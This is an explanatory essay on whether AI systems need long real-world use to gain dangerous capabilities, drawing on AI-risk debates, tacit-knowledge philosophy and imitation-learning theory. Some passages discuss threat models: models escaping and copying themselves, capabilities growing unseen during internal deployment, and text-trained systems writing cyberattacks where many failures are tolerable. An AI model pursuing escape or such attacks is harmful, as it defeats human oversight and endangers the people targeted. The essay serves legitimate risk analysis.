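# Must AI learn dangerous capabilities through long use in the real world, or can it acquire them beforehand?

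## The argument and the terms it uses

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about when an AI system could first become dangerous. The systems they discuss are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. A dangerous capability is the ability to cause severe harm, or to help someone cause it, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some researchers think a system can gain such capabilities only through long experience in the world, so it cannot have them when it has just finished training. Others think it could acquire them before its developer releases it.

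The first view rests on the idea of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, or cannot state, in words. A common example is how to ride a bicycle, which nobody learns from a book. On this view, a system trained on text would be like someone who has memorized every cycling manual but never ridden a bicycle.

### What the proponents argue

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known statement of the argument in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), where chapter 5 disputes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes the central passage in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*. "Most human knowledge is tacit and cannot be codified," Narayanan and Kapoor write, and "beyond a point" further gains in capability will require prolonged learning from interactions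 with people. They add that much of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people, from drug testing to tax policy. They illustrate the difficulty with self-driving cars, which took far longer than experts had expected.

Narayanan later summarised the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, by saying that learning from the internet is over and AI now needs to learn by doing. He explained the mechanism in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which they published in April 2025. Cotra and Narayanan say that a developer has to wait while a system encounters failures under real conditions, and that people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan added that a system can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do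 so while doing real tasks inside real organisations.

Lee set out his own version in 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He holds that intelligence alone cannot replace contact with the world. A chess program can compute the consequences of a move because the rules are simple and both players see the whole board. Most problems require trying things in the world. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a good light-bulb filament, and a company learns whether customers want a product by trying to sell it. More reading also helps little past a certain point. A physics student who has reached the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks will gain little from another 180.

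Lee put this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) he was criticising. Bostrom acknowledged the difficulty but replied that a more intelligent designer might need fewer trials, because it could choose designs that work even when some measurements are uncertain, much as Lego bricks click into place. Lee was not persuaded, at least for the nanotechnology they were discussing, which he expected to take years of physical trial and error. Bostrom's reply still has some force beyond that case, because whoever pursues a goal can choose the method, which partly determines how much trial and error is needed.

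These examples mix three kinds of knowledge that text lacks. Some knowledge is tacit in the strict sense. For example, the newsletter Wyclif's Dust argues that text can contain information about plumbing, but that training to be a good plumber takes a different form. Other knowledge is or could be put into words, but remains in company files and employees' heads. Lee and Narayanan both give this a good deal of weight. A summary of 20VC's *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), a podcast interview with Narayanan, mentions the know-how on office whiteboards that never reaches the web. Finally, there is knowledge that nobody has yet, such as whether an untested drug works.

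These gaps are not equally important to the question of danger. A person who wants to repeat a harm that others have already caused needs no undiscovered knowledge. Private knowledge can leak, or the user can type it in. The bicycle comparison applies only to tacit skill, and a lack of that skill would have to be what limits a new system.

### How developers make a current model

The model is first pretrained on passages of text, mostly from the internet. At each position in a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text teaches the model more than facts. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes the result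 as millions of small text-processing programs that a user can call up again with a suitable prompt.

Narayanan's remark about the internet means that the supply of new text is finite. Lee's 2023 essay in Understanding AI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, while Google's DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model less than half the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens and got better performance. The essay also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 9 trillion words of high-quality text were available and that growing models would use them up around 2026.

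The remark would nearly settle the question if developers trained models only on text, but they also use reinforcement learning after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and actions that scored well become more likely. This happens in training environments, which are simulated or constructed settings for practice. In a typical coding environment, the model receives a faulty program, edits the files, runs commands and reads the error messages. Automatic tests then check whether the program works. The model can fail at the same task a thousand times without affecting any customer. It is literally learning by doing, before release. However, training environments lack the unscripted behaviour of real customers, colleagues and opponents.

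The dispute is partly about whether such practice counts as contact with the world. According to a reply to readers on Understanding AI, synthetic data in most domains can only summarise what the training set already contains, and new knowledge comes only from interactions with the external world. This is reasonable for text that a model writes for its successor. It fits a coding environment less well, because the tests show whether the program ran or crashed, which the model's own text did not contain.

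Deployment, the last stage, is the use of a system for real work, whether by its developer or by outside users. Release is the start of outside use, so a company can deploy a model internally for months before releasing it.

A released language model does not usually change its parameters while people use it. It can take account of what a user writes during a task, and the developer may preserve lessons from use by collecting records and training a later model on them. A skill may therefore require experience from deployment without requiring that the system itself be deployed first, because a new model may start with lessons from the use of earlier ones. Earlier models can also produce training data directly. Lee reports in Understanding AI that Meta's programmers used older Llama models to generate data for training Llama 3.1. The bicycle comparison is misleading here because children do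 not inherit their parents' sense of balance.

### Four claims

The argument that a system cannot be dangerous on the day of its release contains four claims.

- Claim 1: Text alone is not enough to give a system the skills that dangerous action needs.
- Claim 2: Practice in simulations or constructed tasks cannot replace contact with the real world.
- Claim 3: The real-world learning must take a long time and happen in ordinary use, where people can see it.
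- Claim 4: A newly released system is therefore not immediately dangerous.

Claim 1 is fairly easy to support. For a given kind of harm, it only takes one indispensable skill that no text conveys. Claim 2 is much harder to support, because it rules out every substitute that a developer could build, including ones nobody has built yet. It seems least plausible for work done entirely on computers, where a practice environment can run the same software as the real target.

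Claim 3 adds that this learning would be long and visible. Real-world contact could be necessary but brief. Cotra describes the AI companies' hope that, after ten million practice runs in video games, a model might need only 10,000 real-world examples, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. Her numbers are illustrative, and nobody had measured such a ratio. But if something like it holds, a system would need only a short period of real-world learning. Human learning provides little support for Claim 3 either. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Florida required its writer to complete 50 supervised hours of driving before getting a licence, little more than a working week. Those hours followed a whole childhood of seeing and moving about, and the two camps dispute how far pretraining and simulated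 practice can replace that childhood. Even a long period of learning might not be visible, because it could take place inside the developer's own company.

Proving Claim 3 would not be enough to establish Claim 4. Earlier systems may already have done the long, visible learning, so that a new system starts where they stopped. A human user may supply the practical skill that the system lacks. Harmful use may also require less reliability than a commercial product does. Narayanan himself finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than shopping agents, because a shopping agent's mistakes are expensive. An attacker who tries a thousand computers, however, may not mind failing on 990 of them. Claim 4 also covers every dangerous capability, so a single exception would refute it.

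Cotra said Narayanan's slow timetable concerns a universal statement, that AI has replaced every job, so the most cautious adopters determine the date. She was asking where the first explosive consequences would occur. Regulation and customers' preferences slow helpful uses, but illegitimate uses are subject to neither.

Not all proponents assert Claim 4. Narayanan and Kapoor assert Claim 1 and, for progress beyond a point they do not specify, something close to Claims 2 and 3. Narayanan has some reservations even about Claim 3. He told Cotra that a long period of learning was the most likely course but "not logically required". He is also more cautious about Claim 4 than many people who repeat the argument. He says that one should assume every model can escape and copy itself, partly to be conservative, and that safety should not rely on this being difficult. Evidence against Claim 4 therefore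 does not by itself refute him.

He also said that substantial generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count against the speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations. He thought the most persuasive experiment would be to develop some real-world capability mostly in a laboratory. He suggested driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

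### Where the point lies

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on the phrase "beyond a point", but they do not say where the point is. If text and constructed practice can teach a system to hack competently, while running a hospital takes years of experience on the wards, their sentence is true but the system is still dangerous on release. The argument is reassuring only if the dangerous capabilities lie beyond that point.

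Narayanan's remarks have tended to put the limit close to the present. In September 2023 he told Matsakis (2023), in *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*, that scaling, or building larger models with more data, had basically stopped producing gains. By April 2025 he was telling Cotra that reinforcement methods for refining models were now working. The two statements are compatible, but they show that the exhaustion of one source of skill is little evidence of where progress as a whole must slow down.

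An essay on the *scaling hypothesis* put the limit much higher, describing GPT-3 as a sign that large models trained on text could immediately provide other systems with an understanding of the world, of people and of reasoning. Transformer reports that some researchers disagree so strongly that they have left the leading AI companies to work on alternatives. They suspect that the structure of language models, or the way developers train them, keeps these systems from learning as well as people do. But their doubts are about human-like intelligence, and a system well short of that could still write a working cyberattack.

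### Whether oversight can wait

If AI has to learn dangerous capabilities slowly and in public, governments can wait, watch systems in use, see weak forms of a harm before strong ones, and respond in time. Narayanan and Kapoor tend toward this view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in 2025 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that efforts should concentrate on deployment. Narayanan told the podcast of the digital-rights group EFF that attempts to control the technology itself, rather than its use, were almost guaranteed to fail. A reviewer in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, concludes from their argument that new safety laws against catastrophic harm from highly general AI would be premature.

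This policy rests on more than the learning argument. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that limits outside AI systems would restrain even a system that improves its own design, and they want protections that work whatever a model can do, such as tighter security at laboratories that handle viruses. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems do learn to improve themselves in this way.

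The learning argument matters most for the case that worries Cotra, in which companies build a general and flexible system almost entirely through simulated environments and internal deployment. They then use it in the outside world, where products like ChatGPT have prepared nobody for its abilities. Narayanan called this a fair concern but thought it unlikely, "because I believe much of the learning has to happen through deployment". His reassurance is only as strong as Claims 2 and 3. But he supports rules that would let outsiders see how companies use their systems internally. A developer's own use of a system counts as deployment, so a regulator who waits for deployment would still have to begin inside the company, before release.

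## What riding a bicycle shows about practical knowledge

The bicycle comparison comes from twentieth-century philosophers who wanted to know whether a person's skill consists of facts the person knows. Their answers bear mainly on Claim 1, about what text alone can teach.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He was attacking what he called intellectualism, the idea that people act intelligently because they first consider a rule and then apply it. He imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he does not notice which maxim fits the position or does not see how to apply it.

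Ryle's main argument is a regress. If every intelligent act required considering a rule first, nobody could ever begin. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so it would require considering another rule before it, and so on. Ryle adapts a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's to show that supplying more facts does not help. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could go on adding statements for ever, but the pupil would still have to be able to draw the inference.

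More than fifty years later, Stanley and Williamson gave the best-known reply in *Knowing How* (2001). They argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Roughly, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way to ride. Philosophers who hold this view answer the regress by saying that people can use a fact without first considering it. For example, someone leaving a room knows that turning the handle opens the door, and turns it without thinking about that fact.

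*Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) describes this account as highly contested. In *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Bzdak objects that Henry M., an amnesic patient, could acquire and keep new skills but not new facts, which is hard to explain if skills are facts. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that many philosophers had confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. For example, a cyclist with a broken leg may be unable to ride but still know how.

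This dispute matters less for Claim 1 than one might expect, because both sides can agree that reciting a description of a skill is different from having it. Stanley and Williamson's account does not imply that Hannah could learn to ride from a manual. On their account, she has to grasp the relevant fact in a practical way, roughly as "this is how to do it" while she is riding, which reading about it does not give her.

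But a language model does more in training than collect descriptions. Ryle wrote that "we can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods". He meant discipline through exercises, with examples to follow and criticism of mistakes. Pretraining corrects the model's predictions one after another, so it is closer to this than to memorising maxims, and reinforcement learning is closer still.

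Ryle also distinguished drill from training. A circus seal drilled in a trick can only repeat it, while a trained map-reader can judge and correct her own performance. We can test which of these a model resembles by giving it unfamiliar problems. Ryle counted reasoning, joking and persuading juries as knowing how, so a model that draws valid inferences in arguments it has never seen has some practical knowledge in his sense. If it learned to do so from text, text can teach at least some skills.

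### The rule that keeps a bicycle upright

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the bicycle the standard example of practical knowledge. Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, traces the example to Polanyi's book *Personal Knowledge*, where Polanyi explains that cyclists keep their balance by steering towards the side on which they are falling, a principle he says is not generally known. On his account, riders follow this rule without being able to state it, and hearing it does not teach anyone to ride.

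Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives two reasons why verbal instruction is not enough. The pupil has to discover by his own effort which movements will carry out the instructor's words. Paying attention to the separate movements also disrupts the whole action, much as a batsman misses the stroke if he looks at his bat instead of the ball.

Polanyi later stated the rule as a formula, in which the radius of the curve is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. The physics behind it is short. Gravity tips a leaning bicycle further over. If the bicycle follows a curve towards the side of the lean, the rider feels a centrifugal force outwards, which tends to push her upright again. In a steady turn the two effects cancel, which happens when

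tan(lean) = v² / (g·r),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 m/s²) and r is the radius of the curve. At 5 metres per second, an ordinary cycling speed, a lean of 5 degrees needs a radius of about 29 metres. At 2.5 metres per second it needs about 7 metres, because halving the speed divides the radius by four. For small angles the tangent is almost proportional to the angle, which gives Polanyi's version. Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, has the sine of the angle in place of the tangent, but at 5 degrees this changes the radius by less than half a percent.

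The formula becomes less useful as the bicycle slows down. At 1 metre per second, the same lean would require a turn with a radius of little more than a metre. The Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding* explains that the centrifugal force is too weak at very low speeds, and that a force produced by turning the handlebars quickly takes its place, which is why slow cyclists wobble.

A person cannot use the formula fast enough to stay balanced. If we model the bicycle and rider as a single weight one metre above the road, a lean of 1 degree grows to 5 degrees in about 0.7 seconds when nobody steers. In that time the rider would have to judge the angle and speed, work out the radius and turn the handlebars by the right amount. She would then have to start again, because the lean would have changed. A controller that reads a sensor 100 times a second would get about 70 readings in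 that time and do the arithmetic almost instantly.

Such a controller would need more than Polanyi's formula, which gives only the curve for a steady turn. Gourlay thinks Polanyi also misdescribed what riders do. He cites a 1988 study by Doyle, which found from wet tyre tracks that the front wheel turns briefly away from a corner before turning into it. Gourlay's conclusion that Polanyi was completely wrong about how cyclists keep their balance seems too strong, because entering a corner is a different manoeuvre from stopping a fall, and Wertheim says that novices quickly learn to steer towards the lean.

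Still, riders evidently do not compute a radius. Blindfolded riders on a bicycle without the usual self-steering turned the handlebars, after a short delay, according to how fast the bicycle was tipping. They also added occasional brief pushes to control the angle. An engineer can program this way of steering too.

Knowing the rule helps a human much less. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* discusses a cyclist who tried a bicycle with reversed steering. He knew exactly how it differed but still struggled to stay on.

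### Why some knowledge stays unspoken

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins asks what stops people from putting a piece of knowledge into words. He finds three obstacles and names a kind of tacit knowledge after each.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not stated. They may be keeping it secret, they may not realise that the listener lacks it, or nobody may have noticed that it matters. Collins watched a physicist, Bob Harrison, build a type of laser whose electrical leads had to be "short". Harrison made them short by his own standards, and the laser did not work. Once physicists understood the electronics, they could give the limit as 8 inches. A language model can learn such knowledge once somebody writes it down.

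Collins classes balancing on a bicycle as somatic tacit knowledge, which depends on the human body and brain. He imagines riding on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, where the bicycle would fall so slowly that the rider could look up each correction in a booklet. With a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, a fall that takes 0.7 seconds on Earth would take more than a minute. The rider would then be balancing by written instructions, with the same brain and the same rule as on Earth. Human reactions are too slow to do this on Earth. Collins concludes that human limits of this sort have little or no bearing on what machines can do, and he notes that machines already balance bicycles better than people do.

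Machines may have physical limits of their own, however. Collins points out that the body's materials can be useful in ways that are hard to copy. For example, the springiness of tendons may be just right for controlling a limb, and a robot with motors and metal joints would have to produce the same effect by other means. He thinks this is part of why a football-playing machine would be difficult to build, but he regards these as engineering problems that people may or may not solve.

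Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Collins says that Polanyi missed this part of cycling. Someone who can balance still cannot ride safely through a city unless she knows how to catch a driver's eye at a junction and what the driver will take the glance to mean. These conventions differ between Amsterdam, London and Delhi, and people learn them by living among others who follow them. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (2010) quotes an essay in which Collins says that only humans can know these conventions. He is more careful in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, where he says that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit, while collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He adds that most real activities involve all three kinds.

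The bicycle analogy is most likely to support a limit on machines in the case of collective knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars fits this case, since keeping a car upright was never the difficulty. But Collins's main example of collective knowledge is language, where his view now looks weaker. His book prints a paragraph in which most of the words have scrambled letters. People can read it because they understand what it is about, and Collins thinks they learn to do this by living in a society. Current language models can also read such paragraphs, without anyone having written down the rules for them.

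Models' success with language may not carry over to traffic. English speakers have left an enormous written record of how they use the language, and a model can learn the conventions from that record without anyone stating them. Cyclists and drivers have left no comparable written record of their glances at junctions. A text-trained model can therefore learn some social practices, depending on how much of each practice its participants have written down.

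### Four skills and what text contains of them

In chess, Ryle's maxims only describe good play, while records of games contain the moves themselves, though not the moves that the players considered and rejected. A program can also practise without the maxims or the records.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster, because nobody could write down how a master sees the board. IBM's Deep Blue won anyway, by calculating a few moves further ahead than people can and using some rules of thumb to judge positions. Dreyfus replied in 1997 that his criticism had been about programs that imitate human play, but he conceded that he had no right to say computers would necessarily fail. Collins compares this to the asteroid, arguing that a grandmaster with a hundred years for each move could calculate as far ahead as the computer, and would play that way because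 it wins more games. In both cases the machine performed the task without the skill humans need for it.

*Writing code* is the skill that text records most fully. A program is text, and the computer runs exactly what is written. Finished programs leave out the failed attempts and the reasons for each change, but programmers record some of these in version histories and online discussions. Practice in a coding environment can supply much of the rest. The bicycle comparison fits coding badly, and coding is the closest of the four skills to a cyberattack. An attacker would also need facts about the particular network. These may be private, but the attacker can often get them by probing the network.

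A manual on *picking a lock* can explain how to apply a slight turning force, find the pin that resists, lift it until it sets, and go on to the next, but it can't give the reader the feel of a pin setting, which is an essential part of the skill. Similarly, in Polanyi's example, a person using a probe for the first time feels it jerk against the hand, and only with practice comes to feel what its tip is touching. A text-trained model has no hand, and a robot would need force sensors and practice with real or well-simulated locks. But someone who wants to get through the door could also cut the lock, or attack the software if the lock is electronic. Written protocols for some laboratory work in biology may also leave out manual skill that the work requires.

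*Negotiating* is only partly like riding a bicycle. When people bargain by email, the messages record the skill itself. When they meet, a transcript leaves out their tone and facial expressions, and Polanyi observed that people read moods in a face without being able to say which signs they rely on. Neither record shows the lowest offer the other side would have accepted, unless someone disclosed it later. A model can practise against a simulated opponent, but it may learn habits that work only on the simulation. The analogy is therefore fairly good for a long negotiation in person, where trust builds over months, but much weaker for a fraudster who emails thousands of strangers.

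The bicycle analogy holds for bodily skills that people learn by feel, and partly for social practices that are seldom written down. Even in these cases, a person's failure to learn from a book is poor evidence that a machine would fail, because the person may lack speed or attention. A machine may have more of both, and a developer can give it more examples and corrected attempts than any person could get through. But faster calculation cannot supply missing information. If nothing in a system's training reflects how a certain lock feels or what a certain official will accept, the system has to find out by dealing with the lock or the official, or choose a method that does not require the knowledge.

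## What learning theory says about learning to act from records

In behaviour cloning, a program learns to act from recordings of an expert at work, without taking any actions itself while it learns. Each recording is a sequence of situations and the actions the expert took in them. The program learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that matches the expert's choices as closely as possible.

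Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that pretraining is a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the text. Theorems about behaviour cloning are therefore directly relevant to Claim 1.

### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver, who always stays near the middle of the lane. The program steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the edge. The driver never went there, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. The program is now more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from anything in the recordings, a problem called compounding error.

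Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad it can get. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert meets, let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner departs from the expert's path at most about εT times on average. In the worst case, a departure spoils every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. The extra cost is therefore at most

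εT × T = εT².

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is also the maximum possible loss over 100 steps. The theorem therefore does not rule out complete failure by a learner that is right 99% of the time on the recordings.

The bound is an upper limit, and the typical damage may be smaller. If the learner has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average, compared with one if each mistake affected only the step where it happened. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a problem in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. The paper's formula for this problem gives about 29 mistakes for the same values.

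### Corrections while the learner acts

Ross and Bagnell's second paper, with Gordon, introduced a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first learns to imitate the expert from recordings. It then acts by itself, and the expert marks the right action for each situation it reached. The learner adds these corrections to the recordings, trains again on the whole collection, and acts again. After enough rounds, the collection covers the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

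DAgger's extra loss is at most of order uεT, plus a constant, where u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to repair, as when a driver can steer back from the edge of the lane, u is small. If u is about 1, the example above gives a bound of 1 instead of 100, up to constants. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for copying. The theorem also assumes that an expert is available to make corrections. In addition, ε now has to be low across all the situations the program has collected, including the awkward ones, which may be harder to achieve.

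Ross and colleagues tested the method in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart could fall into space. Copying more of a human player's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly alike and rarely included a recovery. DAgger collected about 1,000 corrections over one lap in each round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off. The program steered five times a second, so the 15 rounds amount to about 50 minutes of driving.

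The same problem appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against obstacles because it had never seen the expert standing next to one. A copy trained with DAgger learned to get free.

### When copying is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that a learner does not always have to act during training to do long tasks well, although the earlier results had seemed to show that it must. The paper used behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. Developers use the same loss in pretraining.

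Their proof uses the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run. A 1% chance of error at each step means a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps, if the errors are independent. But if the chance of departing at any point in the run is 1%, departures ruin at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 step per run on average, even if each one ruins all 100 steps. The recordings are enough to limit this chance, because the learner and the expert meet the same situations until they first disagree.

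Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner falls short of the expert by no more than

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recordings, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The number of steps matters only if it increases R. For a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 recordings guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of R, whether each recording has 100 steps or 10,000.

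This guarantee requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that the expert always act the same way in the same situation. If the expert's actions vary, the learner generally needs many more recordings. The number of candidates must also not grow with the length of the task, and it usually doesn't when a model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Under these conditions, even a learner that can act and ask for corrections cannot improve on the guarantee in general. Foster and colleagues also trained copies of experts on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and longer tasks did not make the copies worse. They still expect interaction to help in practice, for instance when a model is too simple to represent what the expert does.

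Rohatgi and colleagues studied learners that cannot fully represent the people they imitate. This is realistic for language models, since a model of limited size may be unable to represent everyone who writes on the internet. They found that next-token prediction can then do worse than the best model available to it, by a factor that grows with the length of the text. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but extracting it can take an impractical amount of computation. The same computational barrier applies to methods that use step-by-step corrections from an expert, so letting the learner act does not automatically remove it.

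### Steering a bicycle and typing commands

Copying can fail much more badly when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a handlebar does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the error of any smooth and simple copy grows exponentially with the number of steps. In one of its bounds, the error grows by 5% per step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps and 17,000-fold over 200, until it reaches a ceiling.

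Learning from recordings is difficult because the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. The recordings fit two possible systems, and steering that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. This happens even with systems that would settle down without steering. For systems that would not, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that learns only from recordings can always avoid exponentially growing errors.

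A slow bicycle tips over if nobody steers it, so this is the closest the theory comes to the bicycle comparison. It supports the intuition that watching riders may not be enough. But Simchowitz and colleagues also point out that the problem disappears in principle if the learner knows how the system responds, and an engineer could supply that knowledge as equations. Recordings alone can also be enough if they show the expert recovering from many different positions.

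*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes two practical remedies: having the learner commit to several actions at a time and collecting more exploratory data. It also notes that errors compound much less when the actions are discrete. Typed commands are discrete, so the exponential results are a poor guide to work done on a computer.

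### Actions taken for hidden reasons

Recordings can also mislead a learner that copies them perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, so in every recording the expert opens the box with the prize. A model trained on the recordings learns that opening either box is always followed by a prize. When it has to choose without being told, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will win, although its real chance is one half.

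Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which is correct only when the expert made the choice. In their notation, θ is the hidden fact and a is the action. After seeing an expert act, one should multiply the probability of each θ by P(a | θ), because the expert's action depended on θ. After acting oneself, one should omit this factor and learn only from what happens next.

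Their second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates the expert plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies by six the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best. The loss divides those odds by three, so they end up twice as high as before the model played. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, such a model settled on the wrong machine. When the researchers left out the factor of six, all three runs ended mostly on the best machine.

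Neither more recordings nor a larger model solves this problem. An expert who knows the hidden fact can fix it by marking the right action while the learner acts, much as in DAgger. Ortega and colleagues conclude that recordings alone can't solve the problem in general without assumptions about what is hidden.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related failure, in which a good action looks bad because most people who take it make mistakes afterwards. For example, a chess sacrifice may lose in most recorded games because few players find the right continuation. A model that imitates the winners may then avoid the sacrifice, even if it could find the continuation itself.

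How much these problems matter depends on how soon the model can learn the hidden fact from what it observes. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect of delusions to be negligible when observations are informative enough. Someone who publishes an account of breaking into a network may not mention how they knew the password. A model that follows the account may guess a password and carry on as if it were right, but the computer will reject a wrong guess and the model can read the error message. A negotiator who misjudges the other side's lowest offer may not get such clear feedback.

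### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A learner may be able to learn how to experiment by copying experts' recorded experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this in an artificial world of five variables, A to E. In each episode, a new random network determined which variables affected which others. The agent had five steps to set variables and watch what changed. It then had to make one particular variable as large as possible.

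The researchers trained the agent only to copy an expert that tested each variable in turn and then used what it had found. D never affected E in the training networks, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on E in the test networks. The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the best strategy more closely than simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or relying on correlations. So it had learned to find and use a connection that was absent from its training.

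In a harder version, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which five. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and ignore the rest, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object in a group was the right one. In the prompt's four worked examples, the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could also solve cases where the answer was the third feature, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers chose examples that worked well on the other two features, so the result shows what the model could do with good prompting rather than what it would usually do.

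These results are compatible with those of Ortega and colleagues. In the five-variable world, the expert did not know the network in advance and had to discover it through experiments. The recordings included those experiments, so the expert's later choices had no hidden reasons. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging also often include the experiments that explain later choices. Lampinen and colleagues argue that reading about an experiment instead of doing it does not turn its results into mere observations.

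Their worlds were very simple, however, with few variables and no feedback loops. The agent also needed to experiment during the test, because it could not work out the network by watching alone. They expect systems with some active training will generally learn more robust strategies.

### What prediction leaves for practice

More recently, *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that a model must gain adequate coverage from prediction before practice can improve it. Coverage is the probability that the pretrained model gives to good responses. Methods such as generating many answers and keeping the best work if and only if coverage is adequate. A model that produces a good answer 1% of the time has a 99% chance of producing at least one in 500 independent attempts, and a reliable test can then pick it out. If a model never produces a good answer, more attempts will not help. The paper also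 proves that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage improves faster than the usual measure of prediction error. A model that usually fails at a task may therefore already have enough coverage to improve through reinforcement learning.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to environments that involve chance. This gives Claim 1 some support, because if text leaves out how a particular environment works, a model trained only on text cannot be generally competent there until it gets that information. But the theorem does not restrict how the agent gets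 the information, which could come from a simulator or from a few experiments in the new environment.

### Why the interaction need be neither real nor long

The theorems support Claim 1 for some skills, such as keeping an unstable machine steady or copying experts who act on private information. They do not support it for skills in general, since Foster and colleagues describe conditions in which recordings are enough. The most pessimistic results also concern recordings that contain too few mistakes and recoveries. The internet contains many failed attempts with corrections, especially in programming, and these partly serve the same purpose as DAgger's corrections.

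Moreover, the bounds concern average performance, which matters less to an attacker who can tolerate many failures. A learner with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 37% of its 100-step tasks without a mistake. If the attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of at least one flawless run in ten.

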